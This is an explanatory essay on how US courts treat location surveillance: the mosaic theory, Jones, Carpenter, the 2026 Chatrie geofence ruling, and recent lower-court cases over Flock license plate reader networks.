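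Cameras in public places are harder to study. In a 2019 survey for the London Policing Ethics Panel, 38% of people aged 16 to 24 said they would stay away from events where police used live face recognition, though many of them might go anyway. Beraja and colleagues (2023) used records of actual protests in China. They found that good weather, which normally brings out more protesters, did so less where local governments had bought more face recognition technology, and concluded that the technology suppresses unrest. Chinese police can detain protesters for actions that are legal elsewhere, so the effect may not be the same size in democracies.

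Evidence about how plate readers affect behavior is mostly individual testimony. Several women whom officers had tracked told the Washington Post that they had changed their routines, and some began driving relatives' cars. Their fear followed proven or alleged stalking, so it is weak evidence of how drivers react when they only know that the cameras exist. Nobody has shown how many people change their plans because of plate readers.

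### Who bears the errors

False alerts affect some drivers more than others. The Institute for Justice's catalog includes two cases in which police recovered a rental car but left it on the hotlist, so officers detained innocent people who were driving it. Cameras also repeatedly mistake some drivers' plates for wanted ones. In Roseville, the system misread one resident's plate at least six times.

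Racial disparities are harder to assess because few departments publish the race of drivers they stop after an alert. In Oak Park, local campaigners found that 84% of drivers stopped after Flock alerts in the first months were Black, compared with about a fifth of residents. The village borders Chicago and many drivers come from outside, so residents are a poor comparison group. The gap could also reflect which cars are on the hotlists or which alerts officers chose to act on. In 2020, police in Aurora, Colorado, acting on a false match, held a Black woman and four children at gunpoint. The city later paid $1.9 million to settle the case.

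In 2019 NIST tested 189 face recognition programs and found that many of them falsely matched Black and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. The best programs showed much smaller differences, and newer software has improved. Most of the people known to have been wrongly arrested in the United States after a face recognition match are Black.

In Los Angeles, 238 of the 298 pole-mounted license plate readers came from two council districts, homeowners' donations or a loan from Flock, and most of these are in the west and northwest. Readers in about 1,500 patrol cars cover the rest of the city, so in most neighborhoods, how often the system scans a driver depends on how heavily police patrol there.

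Officers' misuse falls mostly on women, who were the vast majority of the targets the Washington Post identified. They also have the most difficulty complaining, since the person tracking them may work for the department that would investigate. The woman in Georgia asked for a restraining order against the chief, her former boyfriend, but the judge refused for lack of evidence. The search logs that would have supported her were in the system his department used.

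## How US courts came to protect aggregated location records

Audits can catch officers who misuse location records, but only afterward, while a warrant requirement makes police convince a judge before they look. Police generally need a warrant only if looking counts as a "search" under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches of "persons, houses, papers, and effects". For decades, following a person's movements in public did not count. Judges began to reconsider in 2010, and in *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court protected even two hours of a phone's location records.

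### When the Fourth Amendment applies

A Fourth Amendment search is a government act that intrudes on a protected interest. Police generally need a warrant to conduct one. A judge may issue a warrant only on probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will produce evidence of a crime, and the warrant must specify what police may search. If an act is not a search, the amendment does not limit it, and police may do it to anyone for any reason. Courts usually decide whether an act was a search when a defendant asks the judge to suppress evidence, meaning keep it out of the trial.

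Until the 1960s, courts mostly asked whether officers had trespassed on someone's property. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), FBI agents had recorded a gambler's calls with a device on the outside of a phone booth. The Court held that this was a search even though the agents never entered the booth. Courts still use the test from Justice John Marshall Harlan's concurring opinion, which requires that a person expect privacy and that society accept the expectation as reasonable.

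The Court soon limited the test. It held in *United States v. Miller* (1976) that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the bank's copies of his checks and deposit slips, and in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) that a telephone subscriber had none in the numbers he dialed. Both decisions rest on the third-party doctrine. It holds that information voluntarily given to a company loses Fourth Amendment protection because the customer takes the risk that the company will pass it on. Applied strictly, the doctrine would remove protection from nearly every record that a phone or car sends to a company.

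### From a beeper to a GPS device

In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), officers hid a beeper in a container of chloroform that they suspected someone would buy to make illegal drugs, and used its signal to follow the car carrying it from Minnesota to a cabin in Wisconsin. The Court held that this was not a search because anyone on the road could have seen where the car went. Knotts objected that the same reasoning would let police watch any citizen around the clock. The Court replied that "different constitutional principles" might apply if police adopted such dragnet methods.

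That question arose in the investigation of Antoine Jones, a Washington nightclub owner whom police suspected of leading a cocaine ring. The law professor Orin Kerr (2012) recounts the case in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment*. A judge gave investigators ten days to attach a GPS device to Jones's wife's Jeep inside the District of Columbia. They attached it on the eleventh day, in Maryland, so prosecutors had to argue that no warrant was necessary.

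The device reported the Jeep's position to within 50 to 100 feet every seven seconds while the Jeep was moving. After 28 days the records filled more than 2,000 pages and tied Jones to a house where police found 97 kilograms of cocaine and $850,000 in cash.

In 2010 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reversed Antoine Jones's conviction. Judge Douglas Ginsburg's opinion relied on *Reporters Committee*, the 1989 case about Charles Medico's rap sheet. He reasoned that a collection of someone's car trips can be private even though each trip was public, just as a collection of public arrest records can be.

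The Supreme Court agreed unanimously in *United States v. Jones* (2012) that a search had taken place, but the justices gave different reasons. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for five of them that attaching the GPS device was a trespass on Jones's property. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for four, would have relied on the tracking itself. He pointed out that before computers, following a car for weeks was so difficult and expensive that police rarely did it, and people had come to expect that they wouldn't be followed this way. He accepted short-term tracking but thought that four weeks was surely too long. Justice Sonia Sotomayor joined Scalia's opinion but also wrote that long-term tracking invades privacy, so five justices held that view.

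### The mosaic theory, premise by premise

The mosaic theory is the view that many observations together can be a search even if none of them is one alone. Kerr gave the theory its name in 2010. Until then, judges had examined each step of an investigation separately. Ginsburg's argument can be set out in five steps:

1. Watching a person make one trip in public is not a search.
2. A month of trips reveals things that no single trip does. A visit to a gynecologist reveals little, but a visit to a baby supply store a few weeks later changes its meaning.
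3. No stranger would see the whole month. Someone might follow a driver to the market, but the chance that the same stranger would follow every trip for four weeks is practically zero.
4. The driver has therefore not exposed the whole month to the public and can reasonably expect it to stay private.
5. Recording the whole month is therefore a search.

Critics mostly dispute the fourth step. They can accept the first three and still hold that a list of public trips is public, much as Jane Kirtley argued about arrest records. Kerr adds that combining small facts used to count as good police work. Officers often establish probable cause by putting together observations that are not searches.

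Supporters also disagree about whose expectations matter. Ginsburg asked what a stranger might see, and Alito asked what people expect the police to do. Sotomayor asked whether the government could learn about people's beliefs and sexual habits more or less at will. A month of tracking fails all three tests, but a shorter period might fail only some of them.

Kerr agrees that courts should respond when technology gives police new power, but he objects to the method because it raises questions he thinks judges cannot answer consistently.

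Alito did not explain why 28 days of tracking was too long, so his opinion does not settle whether 14 days would be. If police track a car for five days, stop, and track it for three more days a few years later, a court would have to decide whether to add the two periods together.

The amount of information a GPS device collects depends on how often it records as well as on the length of the tracking. A device that switches on for one hour a day over 28 days could count as 28 days of tracking or as 28 hours. A device that records one position at midnight on the first of each month produces hardly any information, however long it runs.

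Courts that aggregate location records must decide which tracking to count together. State police might track a suspect for five days and federal agents for another five, and they might combine GPS with phone records and officers on foot. In one case, three men accused of running a heroin ring shared three cars. Police tracked one car for two months, another for a few days and the third for two days. It is unclear whether each man could object to the tracking of all three cars or only of the one he drove.

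Kerr also thinks public expectations are a poor guide, since many people learn about police methods from television dramas. He argues that by the time courts have answered all these questions, police will be using different tools. He wants judges to decide that a given method is always a search or never one, as the Court did with the recorder in *Katz*.

A writer for the Cato Institute, responding to Kerr's early blog posts, called his objections forceful but thought that some version of the theory would be necessary once computers made long-term monitoring easy. Other supporters answered that it is the job of judges to settle such questions. Kerr found this reply weak because he thought people who propose a rule should be able to say how it works.

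*The "Mosaic Theory" and the Aftermath of Carpenter* (2020), by the law professor Matthew Tokson, gives a better reply by separating two versions of the theory. Under the strong version, courts would add up everything the government knows about a person. Tokson agrees with Kerr that courts should reject it. Under the weak version, courts consider only how much information one kind of surveillance collects, and Tokson found that judges used it without much trouble. Of 139 opinions that applied the Supreme Court's 2018 ruling on phone records to a new question, 71 considered the amount of data, and none of the other 68 rejected doing so.

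The count shows that judges are willing to consider the amount of data, but not that they would set the same limit. Many of the 68 opinions were cursory or rested on other grounds.

Some researchers have looked for a natural place to draw the line. In *Machine Learning and the Fourth Amendment* (2014), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin describes how he, Renée Hutchins, Tony Jebara and Sebastian Zimmeck used research on machine learning to ask when a mosaic forms. Their article, *When Enough is Enough*, argues that a court that examines each piece of data separately misses the main harm of long-term surveillance, the combined picture of a person's habits and relationships. Kerr criticized this work too.

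### Seven days of phone records and six months of flights

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court considered location records from phones. Police were investigating a series of robberies of Radio Shack and other stores. Using court orders that required less evidence than a warrant, they got records of the cell towers that Timothy Carpenter's phone had connected to. One phone company supplied 127 days of records, averaging 101 positions a day. The records placed him near several of the robberies.

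Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for a five-justice majority that getting seven days of such records is a search. He held that people can reasonably expect privacy in the whole of their movements, the view that five justices had taken in *Jones*. Tracking a phone reveals more than tracking a car, because people carry their phones into homes and doctors' offices. The records also cover the past, so police can reconstruct the movements of someone they had no reason to follow at the time.

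Roberts refused to apply the third-party doctrine. He reasoned that tower records reveal far more than deposit slips, and that people don't share them in any ordinary sense, since a phone creates them simply by being in use. But he called the ruling narrow. The Court did not decide whether police needed a warrant for less than seven days of records or for a list of every phone that had used one tower, and it did not question ordinary tools such as security cameras.

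Three years later, the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit applied *Carpenter* to Baltimore's surveillance planes, which recorded only outdoor movements during the day. A local activist group, Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle, had sued before the first flight and lost before a trial judge and a three-judge appeals panel. In June 2021 the full court ruled for the group, eight to seven. The city had already ended the program, but the case continued because police still held some of the images.

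Chief Judge Roger Gregory wrote that *Carpenter* had separated short-term tracking, which police could always do, from prolonged tracking that reveals habits. The planes had recorded nearly everyone, and police could go back through 45 days of images. The city argued that each track was short and broke off at night, and that people appeared only as dots. Gregory answered that analysts could connect tracks from different days, and that people's movements are distinctive enough for a few points to identify most of them. De Montjoye and colleagues had found the same pattern in phone records.

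Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson dissented. He thought the tracks were too short and fragmented to resemble the records in Carpenter, and that a court should not take a crime-fighting tool away from a violent city whose leaders had chosen it.

The ruling is the clearest application of the mosaic theory to movements made entirely in public. It binds federal courts only in Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia and the Carolinas.

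### The Midlothian robbery

At about 4:50 p.m. on May 20, 2019, a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, at gunpoint and left on foot with $195,000. Witness accounts and camera footage showed that he had come from the corner of a nearby church, apparently talking on a phone, but police couldn't identify him. On June 14 they got a geofence warrant, which requires a company to disclose what devices were in an area during a set time.

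The company was Google, which received its first such warrant in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020. Its Location History service had over 500 million users worldwide and recorded each phone's position about every two minutes, whether or not the owner was using the phone. The geofence was a circle with a radius of 150 meters around the credit union, an area of about seven hectares that included the church. The warrant followed a procedure that Google had worked out with law enforcement:

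1. Google listed, without names, the phones in the circle between 4:20 and 5:20 p.m. There were 19 users.
2. Police chose nine of them, and Google supplied their positions from 3:50 to 5:50 p.m., inside and outside the circle.
3. Police chose three of the nine, and Google supplied their names, email addresses and phone numbers.

One of the three was Okello Chatrie, who had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and headed for a residential area right afterward. Alito's dissent lists evidence that may have come from this lead, including a gun, a confession and nearly $100,000 in bands signed by the teller. Chatrie asked the trial judge to suppress what police had obtained from Google.

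The judge found that the warrant plainly violated the Fourth Amendment but allowed the evidence because the officers had relied on it in good faith. A panel of the Fourth Circuit held that no search had taken place, because the records covered only two hours and Chatrie had given them to Google voluntarily. The full court then split seven to seven on that question and upheld the judge's decision in a single sentence.

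At the Supreme Court, Justice Elena Kagan wrote for a majority that included Roberts, Sotomayor, Brett Kavanaugh and Ketanji Brown Jackson. Neil Gorsuch reached the same result for different reasons. Alito, Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett dissented.

Kagan began by comparing Location History with the records in *Carpenter*.

| | Tower records in *Carpenter* | Location History in *Chatrie* |
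|---|---|---|
| Position | Within an area of 1/8 to 4 square miles | Within about 20 meters |
| Records per day | 101 | 720 |
| Floor of a building | Not shown | Estimated |
| Who consults the records | Phone company | Google and the phone's owner |

At these rates, one day of Location History contains more positions (720) than seven days of Carpenter's records (707). The areas in which the towers placed him were about 260 to 8,200 times as large as a circle with a radius of 20 meters.

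Location History was still not exact. Google attached a margin of error to each position and aimed for a 68% chance that the phone was within it. A phone near the edge of the geofence could therefore appear to be inside when it was outside.

### Why two hours was enough

The government's main argument was that two hours of movements reveal little. Its lawyers wrote that a single stop at a doctor's office does not show why the person went. Kagan answered that some trips, such as a visit to an abortion clinic or a criminal defense lawyer, are private even if a person makes them only once. A geofence also lets police choose a place, such as the site of a political rally or a gun show, and list the people who came.

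She then rejected the idea that a search begins only after police have learned a certain amount. An officer who opens a front door slightly and sees only a rug has searched the house. In *Katz*, the FBI's recording of just 18 minutes of conversation was a search.

Her third argument applies particularly to databases. Limiting the hours does little to protect anyone if police can choose those hours from a complete record of the phone owner's movements. A year contains 4,380 two-hour periods, and police can pick one after they know what happened. Officers who follow someone by car for two hours have to decide to do so beforehand. Kagan wrote that the short time limit is "more a practical benefit to the government than a limit".

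The government also conceded at oral argument that tracking a person into a home, even for two hours, would probably be a search, but pointed out that Chatrie had not gone home. Kagan replied that officers cannot know in advance what records will show, so whether getting them is a search cannot depend on their contents. The records for the nine users included trips to homes, a school and a hospital.

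Finally, Kagan asked how a limit of, say, six hours would work. Police might request the records from 6 a.m. to noon and then from 12:30 to 6:30 p.m., or state and federal agents might each claim a separate six hours. Kerr raised much the same questions about the mosaic theory in 2012, and Kagan's answer resembles the one he proposed. She concluded that getting any amount of location records from a phone company or an app's owner is a search.

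Kerr was nevertheless surprised by how far the ruling went. In Stanford Law School's *Stanford’s Orin Kerr on Court’s Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data*, he says people may now have more constitutional privacy in what they do on their phones than in what they do at home.

### Why the third-party doctrine did not apply

The government argued that Chatrie had chosen to share his location with Google. A phone has to connect to cell towers to work, but Location History was optional, and only about a third of Google's account holders had switched it on.

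Kagan doubted that the choice to turn on the service meant much. Google asked people to turn it on when they opened an account and again when they set up apps, and warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without it. Google did not tell them in the prompt how often it would record their location or how precisely. Kagan also thought the one-third figure was too low, since it appeared to include account holders in countries such as China, where collecting Location History is illegal.

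Kagan's broader objection was that a popularity test would be unworkable. The government's lawyer said that the case would be much closer if 80% of active users had switched the service on. Under that approach, people could lose constitutional protection because an app had become less popular. Nearly everything on a smartphone, including email and online calendars, requires some act of agreement, and Kagan concluded that people don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

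That reasoning applies well beyond location records, but Kagan did not overrule *Miller* or *Smith*. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* describes the decision as modest but points out that the Court has never fully explained why bank records remain unprotected when location records do not. Alito made the same complaint in his dissent.

### Gorsuch's property argument

Gorsuch would abandon both the *Katz* test and the third-party doctrine. He thinks judges cannot know which expectations of privacy are reasonable, and he asked why an hour or two of digital tracking should be a search if an officer could tail the same person for just as long.

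He would ask instead whether police searched something that belonged to the defendant. The Fourth Amendment protects a person's "effects", which in the eighteenth century meant personal property of almost any kind. In its terms, Google called Location History the user's information. Chatrie could edit, export or delete it, and Google promised to protect it from unauthorized access. Virginia law also defines computer data as property. On this view, Chatrie did not give up his records by storing them with Google, just as a driver does not give up a car by handing the keys to a valet.

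Gorsuch's theory has the advantage of not depending on how long police looked, but it protects people only when they have something like ownership of the records. Chatrie could delete his Location History, but drivers have no such control over police photographs of their license plates, so the theory would probably do little for them.

### The dissents

Alito first objected that the Court should not have decided the case. Lower courts had already allowed the evidence because the officers had acted in good faith, the justices had declined to review that question, and Google had stopped storing Location History on its own servers in 2025. He called the opinion advisory because it would not change the outcome for Chatrie.

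On the merits, Alito argued that Chatrie had no claim under any earlier understanding of the Fourth Amendment. Until the late nineteenth century, an order to hand over documents was not a search. If Chatrie had paid a travel agency to plan his road trips and keep a record of them, he could not have objected to the agency disclosing it. Alito also rejected the property argument. Google gave police a spreadsheet of facts about where people had been, and a person doesn't own facts about his past, even if he owns the diary that contains them.

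He then argued that *Carpenter* was different because it involved at least a week of records rather than two hours, tracked a man everywhere he went rather than starting from a credit union, and concerned records that phone users could not avoid creating. If a geofence revealed what someone did inside a private home, a judge could suppress that part and keep the rest.

Alito's strongest point is that protecting location records is inconsistent with leaving bank records unprotected, as *Miller* still does. Card payments can also reveal a person's doctors, politics and religion, and living without a card is almost as difficult as living without a phone. He asked what would happen to Amazon purchases, Google searches and Venmo payments. Kagan's opinion gives two criteria, how revealing the records are and whether the person really meant to share them, but does not apply them to any of those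 examples.

His comparison with a single credit union is weaker, because the second-stage records covered everywhere the nine users went, including several trips to private places.

Barrett joined the part of Alito's opinion that applied *Carpenter* but not the part that attacked it. She wrote that she had "no quarrel" with the 2018 ruling or with the decision to hear the case, but that Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed his public movements to Google. Including Gorsuch, seven justices either supported *Carpenter* or reached a result at least as protective as its rule. Barrett disagreed with the others only about how far that ruling extends.

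### What the Court left open

The Court held that police had searched Chatrie's records, but it did not decide whether the search was legal. It sent that question back to the Fourth Circuit, which must decide whether the warrant rested on probable cause and was specific enough at each stage.

Chatrie's broadest argument was that a geofence warrant is a general warrant, the unlimited authority to search that the Fourth Amendment was meant to forbid. To find 19 phones, Google had to search the records of its 500 million users. He compared this to opening every safe deposit box in a bank because one might contain stolen goods. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit had accepted a similar argument in 2024 and ruled out geofence warrants altogether. If the Supreme Court did the same, it would also endanger warrants for all the phones that used one tower, or for everyone who searched the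 web for a particular poison.

Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, describe a more permissive rule that Kavanaugh raised at oral argument. Police would need probable cause to think that each person in the area was a suspect or a witness. Almost anyone near a midday robbery could be a witness, so the rule would allow many geofences. If a crime occurred at a protest, the rule would also let police identify the protesters.

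Jackson, joined by Sotomayor, would have gone further than the majority and held the second and third stages illegal. The warrant said only that officers would "attempt" to narrow the list, and it gave no criteria for doing so. The officers first asked for further records and account details on all 19 users and reduced the number only because Google insisted, which in her view meant the company had done a judge's job.

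The other open question is the good-faith exception, which lets prosecutors use evidence from a defective warrant if officers reasonably relied on it. Courts exclude evidence to deter police misconduct, and exclusion has little deterrent effect when an officer trusted a judge's approval. UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) predicts that the exception will almost certainly apply to Chatrie. Carpenter also won his constitutional argument and then lost on good faith. Such rulings mostly benefit people whose records police seek later, since officers now know that they need a warrant except in an emergency.

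### Whether the mosaic theory survives

Judges no longer need the mosaic theory for phone location records, because a single short request is already a search. *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy*, from the law firm Stevens & Lee, suggests that the *Chatrie* decision may end the theory in practice because the case involved so little data.

That conclusion is too broad for sensors that record only public places. Kagan distinguished *Knotts* without overruling it, partly because the beeper had stayed on public roads, a fact she called crucial to that decision. One sighting of a car on a street is therefore still not a search. Any protection a driver may have against a long series of sightings comes from considering them together, as five justices did in *Jones* and the Fourth Circuit did in the Baltimore case.

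Interested parties have already drawn opposite conclusions about what *Chatrie* means for license plate readers. Michael Goldsticker, Flock Safety's vice president for litigation, argues in *What the Supreme Court's Chatrie Decision Means for ALPR Technology* (2026) that the opinion supports cameras on public roads because the Court distinguished them from continuous phone tracking. The NACDL, an association of criminal defense lawyers, advises its members to cite *Chatrie* against plate reader networks because the Court recognized that short-term surveillance can be a search. Laperruque and Ringrose think it would be illogical to require a warrant for tracking people inside a church but not for recording everyone who walks in and out.

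Each side can find support in the opinion. Kagan wrote that the amount of information is irrelevant "where the Fourth Amendment applies", which does not settle whether the Amendment applies to movements on a public road. Her argument about choosing a few hours from an all-encompassing database helps the defense lawyers more, because it concerns what police could look up, not what they did look up.

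That argument fits Baltimore's planes well. They recorded most daytime outdoor movement across much of the city, so police who looked at ten minutes of one person's track would have been choosing from a nearly complete record. It fits plate readers less well. Flock's cameras record the average American vehicle a little over twice a day, although a commuter in a city with many cameras may pass a dozen. A court that applied Kagan's argument to these cameras would have to decide how many sightings make a database all-encompassing, which is Kerr's question about density applied to the whole database instead of to one request.

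## License plate networks in the lower courts

Before *Chatrie*, nearly every US judge who ruled on license plate readers held that police could search the records without a warrant. Judges have disagreed since then, and the number of sightings alone does not explain why.

### The Norfolk lawsuit

In October 2024 two drivers, Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington, sued the city of Norfolk, Virginia, over its Flock cameras. Neither was a suspect in a crime. Represented by the Institute for Justice, they argued that the city was searching every driver without a warrant by recording them all and letting officers look back through the records.

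Techdirt's *Federal Court Allows Lawsuit Over Network Of 172 Flock ALPR Cameras* quotes the police chief, Mark Talbot, saying drivers could hardly go any distance in the city without passing a camera. It also reports that police records showed no oversight of officers' access to the data. Within five months, a federal judge let the suit proceed.

The plaintiffs in *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* lost on January 27, 2026. By then the city had 176 cameras in 75 clusters and a 21-day retention period. Over four and a half months, the cameras had photographed one plaintiff about 475 times and the other about 325 times, with two to three full plate matches a day. *Oklahoma Federal Court Finds Warrantless ALPR Search Violated the Fourth Amendment* (MacLean and Zwillinger, 2026) reports that the court found the cameras did not "blanket" the city as the cell towers in *Carpenter* had, and did not reconstruct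 all of the plaintiffs' movements. The court held only that Norfolk had not crossed the constitutional line "today", so a larger network might cross it.

The chief's remark is compatible with Flock's argument that its readers cover a small fraction of a city's roads. If cameras watch one intersection in 20, a trip through 20 intersections has a 64% chance of passing at least one camera (1 − 0.95²⁰), and a trip through 40 has an 87% chance. A sparse network can therefore record most long trips, but only at one or two points each, which supports the judge's finding that the city could not reconstruct whole routes.

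The plaintiffs appealed to the Fourth Circuit, where the case was still pending in October 2026. WV MetroNews' *Does Chatrie Put Flock Cameras on Constitutional Thin Ice?* (2026) points out that the appeals judges will have guidance from the Supreme Court that the trial judge lacked. They must also follow their own court's ruling against Baltimore's surveillance planes. The comparison favors Norfolk on coverage, since the planes recorded whole trips and the city's cameras miss most of each one. It favors the plaintiffs on identification, since Baltimore's analysts saw anonymous dots and every Norfolk sighting comes with a plate number.

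### The Tulsa traffic stop

*United States v. Kyle* began in May 2026, when Freddie Alaniz, a deputy sheriff in Tulsa County, Oklahoma, noticed a car with California plates. He looked it up in two plate reader databases and got more than 50 sightings in several states over about a month. He stopped the driver, Melisa Kyle, questioned her about her travels, searched the car and found a large quantity of methamphetamine.

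Alaniz gave "traffic violation" and "investigation" as his reasons for the database search. Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras* (2026) reports that he had not yet seen a violation when he entered those reasons. *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Alaniz saw Kyle change lanes without signaling before he ran the search. In both accounts, Judge Sara Hill found that his only basis for the search was the California plate.

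On October 1 Hill suppressed the evidence. The government relied on *Knotts*, the 1983 beeper case, in which the Supreme Court held that drivers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their movements on public roads. Hill answered that the beeper followed one chosen car, while a plate database records every car that passes a camera and lets police search past records. She acknowledged that these records were less precise than phone locations but thought they raised the same concerns. She rejected the argument that cars move in plain view because phones also "move in public places where people can see you".

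Flock told Smalley that the ruling contradicted "the overwhelming weight of authority", including recent decisions in Oklahoma, and that it expected an appeals court to overturn it. Hill herself wrote that "nearly every court" had disagreed with her. Her decision does not bind other judges, and it may not settle the plate reader question even in Kyle's case. She also found that Alaniz had illegally prolonged the traffic stop, so an appeals court could uphold the suppression on that ground without ruling on the database.

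### Sighting counts do not separate the two cases

At two to three full matches a day and a 21-day retention period, Norfolk would have about 42 to 63 sightings of each plaintiff on record. Kyle's record held just over 50, fewer than two a day. If the outcome depended only on the number of sightings, the two cases should have come out the same way.

One difference is that Hill involved a record that crossed state lines, while the Norfolk case involved a single city's network. A multistate record shows long journeys that a city network would miss, though sightings concentrated in one city may reveal more about where a driver lives and works.

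The lawsuits also differed in scope. Kyle challenged one search that an officer ran without a good reason, while the Norfolk plaintiffs challenged the whole system, including its use to find stolen cars and robbers. A judge can suppress the evidence from one search without shutting off a city's cameras, which makes a ruling like Hill's easier to reach.

### Other rulings

The table lists the main rulings of 2026.

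| Case and date | Records or network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Schmidt*, federal court in Virginia, January | One city, 42 to 63 sightings of each driver per retention period | No search |
| *United States v. Riley*, federal court in California, September | Four photographs from each of two cities | No search |
| *Kyle*, federal court in Oklahoma, October 1 | More than 50 sightings in several states over a month | Search, evidence suppressed |
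| San Jose, California state court, October 2 | Nearly 500 cameras in one city | Lawsuit dismissed |
| Federal court in Alabama, November | Search of Flock's database for a suspect's car | No Fourth Amendment violation |

Orin Kerr, in Reason, described *Riley* as the first ruling he knew of on plate readers after *Chatrie*. Police investigating two kidnappings searched Flock camera data from Culver City and Carson and obtained eight photographs. The judge held that these could not recreate the defendant's routes or reveal anything about his private life. The ruling is a weak precedent for larger searches because police obtained so few photographs.

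In Alabama, Judge Bill Lewis rejected Hill's reasoning. The defendant, accused of taking a minor across state lines for sex, had asked him to follow her ruling. *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026) reports that Lewis described each record as a snapshot of a car on a public road, taken only when the driver passes a camera. Hill had warned that plate readers might one day amount to a fleet of drones over a city, and Lewis replied that he had to rule on the facts as they were. His answer is sound for cameras that do not exist, but *Carpenter* requires courts to take account of more advanced systems already in use or in development.

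State courts have mostly favored the police too. State judges in Norfolk had sometimes suppressed plate reader evidence, but in *Commonwealth v. Church* (2025) the Court of Appeals of Virginia reversed one such order. Flock Safety cites *State v. Simonson*, in which a Washington appeals court rejected a comparison between plate photographs and phone tracking.

An Oklahoma judge in McClain County, however, refused to admit plate reader evidence in 2024. According to KGOU's *Oklahoma lawmaker warns against AI license plate tech helping criminals* (2024), the judge relied on state statutes, including a 2016 law meant to reduce the number of uninsured drivers. The state legislature could change those statutes, but it could not override a ruling based on the Constitution.

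Tokson (2026) argues in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* that recent federal and state cases indicate that warrantless use is unconstitutional. His title overstates the trend. As of November, judges had ruled for the police far more often than against them, and Lewis ruled for the police two weeks after the article appeared. Tokson's argument is stronger as a prediction about appeals courts, because most of the earlier rulings came before *Chatrie*.

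### The San Jose lawsuits

San Jose faces two suits over nearly 500 license plate cameras. In November 2025, the ACLU of Northern California and EFF sued in state court on behalf of two nonprofits, one that serves immigrants and one that represents Muslims. They relied on the California constitution, which explicitly protects privacy. The city argued that nobody has a general expectation of privacy in a vehicle's location or appearance on a public road (City of San Jose's *Defendants’ Reply to Plaintiffs’ Opposition to Demurrer to Plaintiffs’ Complaint* (2026)).

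Judge Jeffrey El-Hajj dismissed the suit the day after Hill's ruling. KQED's *South Bay Judge Rules San José's Flock Cameras Don't Invade Privacy* reports that he relied on a 2024 state appeals decision about surveillance cameras in San Diego. Saira Hussain, an EFF lawyer quoted in KTVU's *Judge issues tentative ruling in San Jose ALPR suit*, had argued that a plate network is more like phone tracking than like "simple surveillance cameras". Her objection has force because footage from a video camera is not indexed by plate number. The case ended before either side had to present evidence, so unlike the Norfolk court, El-Hajj did not examine how often the cameras recorded anyone. The groups appealed in November, according to Cedar News' *Civil liberties groups appeal San Jose ALPR court loss* (2026).

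Three residents brought the other suit, *Tan v. City of San Jose*, in federal court in April 2026. Reason's *San Jose's creepy and deeply intrusive ALPR camera system is unconstitutional* (2026) reports that the residents want police to delete records or block access to them after 24 hours, unless police have a warrant or a recognized exception applies. Police could still receive hotlist alerts and search the past day's records. At Norfolk's rate, an officer without a warrant would find two or three sightings of a typical driver.

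### Five tests for a plate network

Judges who side with the police usually emphasize the gaps between cameras. In *Commonwealth v. McCarthy* (2020), police had tracked a suspected heroin dealer with four cameras on the two bridges to Cape Cod, and the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court held that so few cameras could not reveal the whole of his movements. It added that enough cameras in enough places would, but it did not say how many. Counting cameras is also a poor measure, because ten on main roads may record more trips than a hundred on side streets. A better measure would be the share of an ordinary driver's trips that the network records, though police and defendants would need experts to estimate it for each city.

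A camera network that records a driver two to three times a day holds 42 to 63 sightings of that driver if it keeps records for 21 days, and about 730 to 1,100 if it keeps them for a year. San Jose originally kept its records for a year and paid Flock an extra $300 per camera to do so. A short retention period makes a network easier to defend in court, but only if police cannot search older copies of the records elsewhere.

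Unlike a phone, a plate reader on a highway does not track people indoors. But police sometimes need a warrant even to record what is visible from the street. Reason (2025) reports that the supreme courts of Colorado and South Dakota required one for cameras that police had aimed at a home for months, because the footage showed residents' routines. Flock's customers include homeowners' associations, and a plate reader at the only entrance to a subdivision could similarly show when each household comes and goes.

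If recording a plate is a search, police would need probable cause for every passing car, which would end the networks. If the search occurs only when an officer looks up a car's history, the cameras could stay, but each lookup would need a warrant. Hill suppressed the results of a query, although much of her criticism concerned the mass collection behind it. In the Baltimore case, the Fourth Circuit said that accessing the data was a search, but it also held that running the program without warrants was unconstitutional.

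A California appeals court drew a similar line in a suit against a private company that collects plate data, though the case concerned a state statute rather than the Fourth Amendment. Law360's *Data Capture Alone Doesn't Violate Calif. License Plate Law* reports that the court refused to revive the suit because the driver relied on a "subjective belief" that the company had invaded his privacy.

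In *Kyle*, Alaniz had a hunch at best, while the police in *Riley* were investigating two kidnappings. That makes *Kyle* the more sympathetic case. Under current law, though, a good reason can justify a search, but the reason for a lookup does not determine whether it was a search. An appeals court could still require reasonable suspicion, a lower standard than probable cause, for some lookups. That would have blocked Alaniz's lookup without requiring a warrant in every case.

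### What an appeals court would have to decide

Cases about police use of plate readers have reached at least four federal appeals courts. MacLean and Zwillinger list *Schmidt* in the Fourth Circuit, *United States v. Brownlee* in the Fifth and *Scholl v. Illinois State Police* in the Seventh, where a trial judge had rejected a challenge to a statewide network. The Eleventh Circuit heard *United States v. Slaybaugh* on July 29 and had not ruled by mid-September. *Slaybaugh* is an appeal from an earlier ruling by Lewis, and a reversal would undermine his November decision for the police. Georgia and 15 other states support the police in *Slaybaugh* (Office of the Georgia Attorney General's *Brief of Amici Curiae State of Georgia and 15 Other States* (2026)).

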